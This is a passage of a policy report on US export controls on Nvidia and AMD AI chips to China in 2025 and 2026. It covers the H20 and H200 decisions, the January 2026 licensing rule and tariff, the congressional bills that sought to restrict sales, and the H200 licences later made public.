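Beijing may also have been bargaining for a better chip. On August 11, while defending the H20 deal, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of Blackwell, its most advanced chip. That gave Beijing a reason to wait. But if Beijing only wanted a better chip, it should have welcomed the H200 when Washington offered it. In early 2026 Nvidia still did not know whether China would allow H200 imports.

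Security fears fit the warnings about government work, but they explain the pressure on private companies less well, especially if those companies could still buy from AMD. China's drive for self-sufficiency best explains why the refusal lasted. Lutnick's remark and the tracking proposal help explain why it began when it did.

### A policy that needed Chinese buyers

Sacks had argued in July that it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. By October Nvidia had American permission to sell the H20 in China but was selling almost nothing there. Beijing could still tell Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Without sales, the H20 could not provide the main benefit in Sacks's argument, which was to take business from Huawei and tie programmers to Nvidia's software.

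The refusal also weakens the idea that the H20 was a valuable concession in the trade talks. If Beijing had given up rare earths to get the chip, it would be odd to discourage companies from buying it a few weeks later. Beijing may have wanted the precedent of a relaxed control more than the chips, or American officials may have overestimated how much it valued the H20.

The harm that the China hawks feared did not come about either, at least not through licensed H20 sales, since five thousand chips would add very little to China's computing power. In that respect the result was close to that of a continued ban, but the United States had now shown that it would negotiate over a security restriction and lift it in exchange for money.

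Supporters of chip exports often compared AI with 5G, the mobile phone technology in which Huawei became a world leader. "America cannot repeat 5G", Nvidia said when reporters asked about the payment. The comparison works better for countries with no chip industry to protect, where buyers can choose on price and quality. One customer outside China bought about $650 million worth of H20s in the quarter before the expected sales to China failed to appear, according to a filing by Nvidia.

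The obvious way to rescue the policy in China was to offer a stronger chip, because Beijing would lose more by refusing it. But Sacks had defended the H20 as too weak to help China much, and he could not say the same of a chip good enough to overcome Beijing's objections.

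## Blackwell refused and the H200 allowed, October 2025 to January 2026

The stronger chip under discussion was the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip meant for China. Jensen Huang asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales there, and Trump wanted to raise the request with Chinese leader Xi Jinping when they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) report in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* that Trump's advisers talked him out of it shortly before the meeting.

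Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also opposed them, although in July Lutnick had defended selling the H20. This account comes from unnamed current and former officials, who described Trump's top advisers as almost united in opposing the sales.

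Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about chips but not about approving Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). In early November he told *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips "other than the United States", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). Taken literally, that would have ruled out the Blackwell sales to the Gulf that the Commerce Department approved later that month.

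Sacks does not appear to have taken a public position on the B30A. On October 6 he had defended the sale of "deprecated" chips to China and told Bloomberg Television, "I consider myself to be a China hawk" (Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025)). His rule that the best chips should stay out of China did not settle whether to allow the B30A, which belonged to the newest generation but was weaker than the Blackwells that Americans could buy.

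Selling a weaker chip offers little protection if the buyer can make up the difference by buying more. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from the B300, the leading Blackwell chip.

The negotiations also gave Trump less reason to offer Blackwell. According to Wei and colleagues, the United States was already preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets. On November 1 the two governments announced a one-year truce in which Beijing agreed to suspend its rare-earth restrictions, so Trump got what he most wanted without selling the chip.

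The administration left open the possibility of selling Blackwell to China later. The White House press secretary said on November 4 that the administration was not interested in selling the chip to China "at this time", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested that China might get it once it was outdated, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’* (Clifford, 2025).

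### The decision of December 8

Five weeks after the truce, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell. According to Capacity's *Trump approves Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025), he wrote on social media that the chips would go to "approved customers" and that Xi had "responded positively". The government would take 25 percent, up from the 15 percent it had asked for on the H20, and AMD and Intel could sell on the same terms. The approval did not cover Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Trump announced no limit on the number of chips.

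Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) gives the fullest account of the reasoning, quoting one anonymous person familiar with the deliberations. According to that person, officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to selling it all of them to overwhelm Huawei. They settled on the H200 because it would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead while drawing Chinese developers towards American technology. It is unclear whether Rubio, Greer and Lutnick, who had opposed Blackwell sales, also opposed selling the H200.

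The failure of the H20 sales also influenced the choice. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that some White House officials thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 had helped Huawei, and hoped the H200 was powerful enough for China to accept. After meeting Trump on December 3, Huang told reporters he did not know whether China would take it.

Officials also believed that Huawei had nearly caught up. They judged that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. But the Huawei system needs 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many, so Huawei can compete this way only if it has plenty of chips. The officials thought it would, and expected it to make a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times the government's June estimate for 2025.

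Published estimates were far lower. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected 300,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire deliberately assumed a much higher two million Huawei AI chips. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

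If the officials were right, Nvidia would take customers that Huawei might have needed, but if the published estimates were more accurate, most H200s would simply add to China's supply, as with the H20.

### Was the H200 one of the best chips?

In July Sacks had said the United States should not sell China its "best and latest" chips. By December he was calling the H200 a "lagging" technology, Advisor Perspectives reported. Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2023 and began shipping it in 2024. It uses the same processor as the H100, so it has the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster.

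| | H20 | H200 | Huawei Ascend 910C | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 12,800 | about 60,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

The H200 looks old next to Blackwell, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests. The B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 cannot do. With 8-bit arithmetic, the B300's TPP is about 40,000, or 2.5 times the H200's. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that developers still did most of their training with 8-bit or longer numbers, and that Chinese companies could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 percent higher cost. Running finished models on H200s would cost between about the same as on Blackwells and five times as much, depending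 on the work. If 4-bit training became common, the H200 would fall much further behind.

The H200 was also still widely used. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

The H200 sale fits the wording of Sacks's July statement, because Nvidia had a better and newer chip than the H200, but it doesn't fit his argument at the time that the H20 was too weak to help China much. The H200 was better than anything Huawei made, and McGuire notes that Huawei did not plan to match it until the end of 2027.

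The decision is even harder to reconcile with Sacks's argument in April that the H20 should be restricted because of its memory bandwidth. The H200 has more bandwidth than the H20 and, by McGuire's calculation, 20 percent more than the B30A, which Trump had just refused to sell.

Unlike either of the limits Sacks had defended, an 18-month lag depends on Nvidia's release schedule, so the chips China could buy would keep improving even if Huawei's did not. Blackwell would eventually qualify too, as Bessent had suggested.

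### How much computing power China would gain

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the effect would depend on whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million. Most of the December estimates assumed the larger number, because Trump had announced no limit.

McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more new computing power that year than he expected it to be able to produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese technology companies each put a quarter of the chips, 750,000, in a single data centre, each data centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

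The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much China bought and how far American developers could use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

These are estimates of what China could gain if it bought as many chips as it could use. They show why a quantity limit mattered, but China might buy fewer, since Beijing had just turned down the H20.

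Defenders of the sale could point out that the controls had not stopped DeepSeek and Alibaba from producing excellent models. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS replied that the controls were why the first cluster of a million chips was likely to be American. Albergotti quotes Allen's Senate testimony, in which Allen cites DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban and that "Money has never been the problem". This is good evidence that Chinese developers wanted more American chips, but not that their government would let them buy any.

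Some buyers were already getting the chips illegally. ChinaTalk noted that on the morning of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Texas publicized an operation that had intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s.

### "They're rejecting our chips"

On December 12, four days after the announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was "rejecting" the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence". He said that the administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling China lagging chips, but that Beijing had worked this out and was protecting Huawei.

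Sacks said the next day that he was referring to a Financial Times story that Beijing would make companies justify their purchases. "Rejecting" was an overstatement, because Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the H200.

Sacks still acknowledged in this remark that the plan could work only if Beijing allowed it, and that Beijing had an obvious reason not to. His explanation also weakens the case for choosing the H200, because a stronger chip would not remove an objection based on independence.

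Sacks did not concede that the sale was dangerous, and if Beijing had refused the H200 completely, the critics' estimates would not have come true. Partial acceptance was a worse outcome for his argument. Beijing could allow H200s for the training work that Huawei's chips did badly and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then get much of the computing power that worried the hawks, while Nvidia would get little of the lasting market share that Sacks wanted.

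By mid-January, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies to buy H200s only when "necessary" and were discussing exemptions for research, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp of Chinese commentators who wanted to buy because they thought China would fall behind without the best available chips.

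### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Companies still need a licence to send an H200 to China. BIS previously reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial. It now judges each one individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions, and otherwise still presumes denial.

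A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published figures. The bandwidth limit covers the main thing TPP leaves out, but it is high enough to admit both chips.

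The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes new chips designed only for China, including the B30A.

The new treatment covers only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from another country and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of approval for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. This partly addresses McGuire's concern that Chinese companies would use American chips to compete with American cloud companies worldwide.

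**The volume cap.** The total TPP that a company ships to China in a given chip may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip since launch. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them for use in the United States, which gives

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Including AMD's MI325X, the total is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. It would not grow much, because American buyers had mostly moved on to newer chips. But each kind of chip has its own cap, and CNAS estimated that the total would reach 2.3 million if BIS also licensed H100s and other older models.

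The cap is well below the three million chips McGuire had assumed, but it is still 17 times the diffusion rule's ordinary three-year cap for a country such as India or Poland.

CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so sales at the cap would more than triple its supply of new computing power for the year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, similarly estimated an increase of more than 250 percent. Both estimates depend on Huawei's output. If Huawei could make three million 910Cs, in line with White House officials' expectations, the equivalent of about 2.4 million H200s, sales at the cap would increase China's supply by only about 37 percent.

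Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. CNAS doubted that anyone could honestly certify this for newly made H200s. The H200 shares a manufacturing process and packaging with Blackwell, and the head of TSMC, which makes both, had said that demand for its most advanced capacity was about three times supply. Two of the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold all their 2026 output. An exporter could more easily certify chips already in stock.

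The condition protects only American customers. Chinese orders could delay those of a Japanese or Emirati company without breaking the rule, which would work against Sacks's aim of spreading American chips among friendly countries.

An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The testing should catch mislabelled chips, but it doesn't control where they go afterwards.

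BIS relies on promises for that. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's security, and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to customers it has not disclosed.

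CNAS called these provisions almost unenforceable because they require companies such as Alibaba to keep China's military from using their machines, even though Chinese law obliges those companies to help the military. It cited CSET research that found nearly three quarters of the companies that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS thought location checks on the chips could help prevent physical diversion but not remote access.

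Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The conditions give BIS wide discretion. It could use the supply condition to refuse almost everything, or accept the exporters' certificates and approve sales up to the cap. It could also approve sales above the cap, since a presumption of denial allows exceptions.

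### Collecting the 25 percent

Trump imposed the 25 percent, which is not in the rule, through a January 14 proclamation as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips.

The United States charges for H200 exports to China through an import tariff, a strange method that works only because the chips must be tested in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could once have shipped it directly from there to China. Nvidia now has to bring the chip to the United States for testing, and pays the tariff when it arrives, before sending it to China.

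Two further provisions direct the tariff at those chips. The tariff exempts imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, government use and most other domestic purposes. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. According to CNAS, the H200 and the MI325X were the only chips covered by both the tariff and the new licensing policy.

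Bloomberg's analysts thought the H200 could bring in $10 billion a year in China if Beijing allowed it. The tariff on chips valued at that amount would raise $2.5 billion.

The arrangement has a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent payment, for which the administration had named no statute. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court observed in February 2026 that Section 232 authorizes duties, in a ruling that struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under another law. That weakens the objection that only Congress can tax, because Congress had delegated this power.

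It is less clear that Trump used the power for its purpose. The proclamation says that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but the tariff spares nearly all the chips that Americans use and falls on chips that enter the country only because BIS requires them to. Trump also announced the 25 percent on December 8, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that is supposed to justify it.

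The ban on licence fees remains a serious obstacle, because the Congressional Research Service thinks its wording could cover a fee imposed under a different law. Dong argues that the government has only moved the payment from the licensing office to customs. The government's best reply is that the tariff and the licence do not cover exactly the same chips. Some chips imported for American use might be subject to the tariff, and a chip made in the United States could be exported to China without it. But to the extent that the tariff was designed to fall on licensed exports, these exceptions are only theoretical.

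The new method may have weakened the government's position under the constitutional ban on export taxes. The government can no longer argue that the chips ship from Taiwan, because the H200s have to leave from the United States. It can still argue that it taxes the chips as imports, but courts look at what a tax does in practice, and these chips enter the country only to be exported.

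## Attempts in Congress to restrict chip sales, 2025 to 2026

Trump opened H200 sales to China without a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act leaves the limits on chips to the president, so legislators who wanted firmer limits had to pass a new law. China hawks in both parties backed five main bills in 2025 and 2026, and Sacks publicly opposed two of them, the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. None of the five had become law by December 5, 2026, but congressional leaders had just agreed to put some of them into the annual defence bill.

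### Location checks and remote access

On May 15, 2025, while Trump was announcing his chip agreements in the Gulf, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act to combat chip diversion. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House China committee, among the seven members who joined him.

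The Senate text (U.S. Congress) gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every chip the bill covers have a way to verify its location. Huizenga's amendment of August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) allowed a year and required only technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law passed.

Sacks had recommended visits to count server racks, and location checks would work between those visits. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had asked agencies to explore location checks. The bill would have required them, and Sacks does not appear to have campaigned against the bill.

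A location check cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act to address this problem. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), he said controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. Huizenga argued that if a Chinese company can't buy a chip, "you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

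The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another place, where the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations, as it does with exports. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval. The bill does not require BIS to restrict anything, so an administration that wanted to allow unrestricted chip rentals could leave the power unused.

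The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. All 22 opponents were Republicans, and the bill authorized no new money for BIS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Lawler thanked Speaker Mike Johnson for helping to bring the bill to a vote. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, criticized the end of the diffusion rule. He conceded that the rule was "not perfect" but complained that Trump had not replaced it.

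The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a version from Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. BIS restricted some remote access in November 2026 without waiting for Congress, but its rule applies when someone supplies the chips. Lawler's bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including the use of chips already installed.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill on September 2, 2025 (Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025)). It was meant to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, and it applied to sales in about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. Exporters applying for a licence would have to certify that they had first publicly offered the chips to Americans, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act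 would undermine US AI preeminence*. MeriTalk reported that American buyers would have 15 days to accept. Exporters would also have to fill their outstanding American orders and could not offer foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

The effect would have depended on the chip. American buyers were waiting for Blackwells, so Chinese orders for them would rarely have gone through. Few American buyers wanted the H20, so most sales of it to China could probably have gone ahead after a delay.

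In September Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. The administration worried that it would undermine the plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. In a post on X, Sacks warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips. He wanted looser controls so American companies could sell more widely, especially to allies.

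The concern about the China deals was well founded, since the bill would have put a new condition on H20 sales that the White House had already promised to allow. The point about allies is weaker because the requirement to offer chips to Americans first did not apply to exports to Europe, India or the Gulf, where Sacks most wanted American technology to spread.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would revive key features of the diffusion rule, and objected that it covered older AI chips too. The comparison would have appealed to Republicans who had agreed with Sacks that the diffusion rule should be rescinded. But Sacks had attacked that rule for capping sales to friendly countries, and the GAIN AI Act had no such caps, so a Republican could consistently oppose the rule and support Banks's bill.

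In September Banks answered the administration in its own terms, calling the bill "simply an American first amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and a leading voice of the populist right. Warren said it would keep American start-ups from waiting behind "China's tech giants". The bill's other backers included the Republicans Tom Cotton and McCormick and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*.

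On October 9 the Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20. The vote is little evidence of support for the chip measure, because senators were voting on the whole bill and Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who managed it, had put the measure in a package of amendments considered uncontroversial. Still, Wicker had kept it in after Sacks asked Republicans to take it out.

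The House version of the defence bill did not contain the measure, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. By November 19 the White House was moving to block it, Axios reported. Amazon and Microsoft liked changes to the measure that exempted some "trusted" companies from export licensing. As large buyers of chips, they also stood to gain from being placed ahead of Chinese customers. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, lobbied against the measure.

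Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out in early December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia. Without the act, American buyers had no legal right to buy H200 chips ahead of Chinese buyers when Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept part of the bill by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Banks's office later said that the rule had adopted the bill's core principles. However, BIS can remove the requirement at any time, which it could not have done if Congress had made it law.

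Transport Topics reported that the hawks planned to turn to the SAFE Chips Act after the defeat. The bill would have written the existing limits into law, preventing the administration from relaxing them by rule or letter. Congressional leaders did not include it among the chip bills they later chose for the 2027 defence bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement, Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to hostile countries "just as it does with arms sales", Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Moolenaar was a cosponsor.

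Sacks opposed the bill on X, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). So did the activist Laura Loomer, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Bannon had given Banks a platform for the previous chip bill, so the populist right was divided over the bills. Axios summarized the opponents' case in terms close to those Sacks had used for months.

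Mast replied that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). He also presented the bill as supporting Trump's policy. It would write security requirements from the H200 rule into law and speed up exports to allies. Mast and Sacks both supported exports to allies but disagreed about sales to China.

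The committee approved Mast's bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Sacks's opposition had swayed very few members. Democrats including Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported the bill after the committee made it stricter by adding a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026)).

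Congress can block an arms sale by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 with three on weapons for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. If the bill's review of chip sales worked the same way, Congress could delay a sale and draw attention to it but could seldom stop it. The ban on the most advanced chips was stronger because it would not need a new vote for each sale.

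### Why large majorities changed so little

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the remote-access bill by 51 votes to none and, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, the Chip Security Act by 42 to none. A bill approved in committee must still pass the full House and then the Senate in the same form. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, and its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, did not publicly support the main chip bills until December 3, 2026.

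Scott's committee was a bigger obstacle to the remote-access bill than Trump was. The House had passed the bill with 94 percent of the votes cast, more than the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it.

A veto was a more serious threat to the GAIN AI and OVERWATCH bills, which Sacks opposed from inside the White House. An override would have required many Republican senators to vote openly against Trump on a matter he considered his to decide.

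The hawks avoided that problem by attaching their measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who wants money for the military is unlikely to reject it over a section on chips. But a small group of negotiators settles the final text and can remove a measure without any member having to vote against it, so an opponent with access to them does not need a majority. Nvidia and the White House defeated the GAIN AI Act this way. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

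Trump signed the 2026 defence bill on December 18, 2025, after the House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The bill included none of the five chip bills, but it restricted American investment in China through the FIGHT China Act. In the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), Scott counted the act among his committee's successes. The act was still the hawks' main legislative gain a year later.

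### The 2027 defence bill

The hawks tried again in July 2026, four months after Sacks left. The Senate manager's amendment, the package of changes Wicker had used for the GAIN AI Act, now included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. The new version of the OVERWATCH bill shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months.

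Banks said the bill wrote Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). It matched Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China, but it would have stopped him from later allowing those sales. He had wanted to discuss Blackwell sales with Xi in October 2025.

The bill would also tighten the rules for weaker chips. The January rule relied on exporters to certify that their sales would not hurt American supply. Banks's bill would require the Commerce Department to certify this to Congress before approving a licence. If the Center for a New American Security was right to doubt such promises about newly made H200s, the requirement could have blocked many sales.

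The defence bill then ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, and arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter-identification measure. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies used the delay to lobby the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

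A scandal at Nvidia revived the bills in November. Jensen Huang resigned and returned within two weeks after reports of a relationship with a person suspected of spying for China, a suspicion he disputes. On December 3, shortly before questioning Huang at a televised hearing, Scott agreed to include the three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who gives the agreed terms:

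- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also took in language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
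- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chip-making equipment with American ones. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft had banned such servicing outright.

The Chip Security Act is milder than the 2025 texts because it allows a choice between tracking and monitoring, while they required verifying location. Depending on how Commerce wrote the rules, inventory monitoring might be little more than the counting Sacks had recommended. Nvidia had already taken a step toward tracking on November 30, when it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track them for American government audits.

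Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted more defence spending and money for the Iran war. But in the summer Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

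## H200 licences and shipments after Sacks left, 2026

Sacks left his post before Nvidia had sold a single H200 in China under the January rule. He confirmed his departure on Bloomberg Television on March 26, 2026 (PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*). He remained an adviser as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who had suggested putting location tracking in Nvidia's chips. Trump had appointed the council's first members on March 25 (the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and David Friedberg, one of Sacks's podcast co-hosts, according to AIP, a physics organization. The council makes recommendations and has no part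 in licensing.

The White House did not plan to replace Sacks, according to Wyde, a cryptocurrency newsletter. Sriram Krishnan, who had led the Gulf negotiations with Sacks, stayed on as an AI adviser, but in June he was also preparing to leave to start his own AI policy institution (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Nobody appears to have formally taken over the chip portfolio. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the official speaking most openly about it.

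In June, Sacks estimated that the US led China in AI by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the H200 licences that BIS granted under the policy he had defended.

### What BIS approved

Those licences became public on November 19, 2026. Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets a congressional committee release them if secrecy would harm the national interest. Brian Mast, who wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, used that power as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In its announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called the release the most detailed disclosure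 in the history of the Export Control Reform Act.

Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, with some approvals in the names of subsidiaries.

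| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu, a search company | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | none listed | 4,000 |
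| Rest of the total | | | about 308,000 |

Seven of the nine entries are exactly 75,000 chips, so BIS was probably limiting how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. In December 2025, McGuire had worried about four Chinese companies each putting 750,000 H200s in one data centre. The largest approvals in the table were for 150,000 chips, a fifth of that number.

The AMD figures are harder to reconcile with the January rule's volume cap. CNAS had estimated that the cap would let AMD ship the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, but the 300,000 AMD chips in the table are equivalent to nearly 400,000 H200s. Either AMD had sold far more MI325Xs in the US than CNAS thought, or BIS approved more chips than the cap would let AMD ship, or BIS made an exception to the cap.

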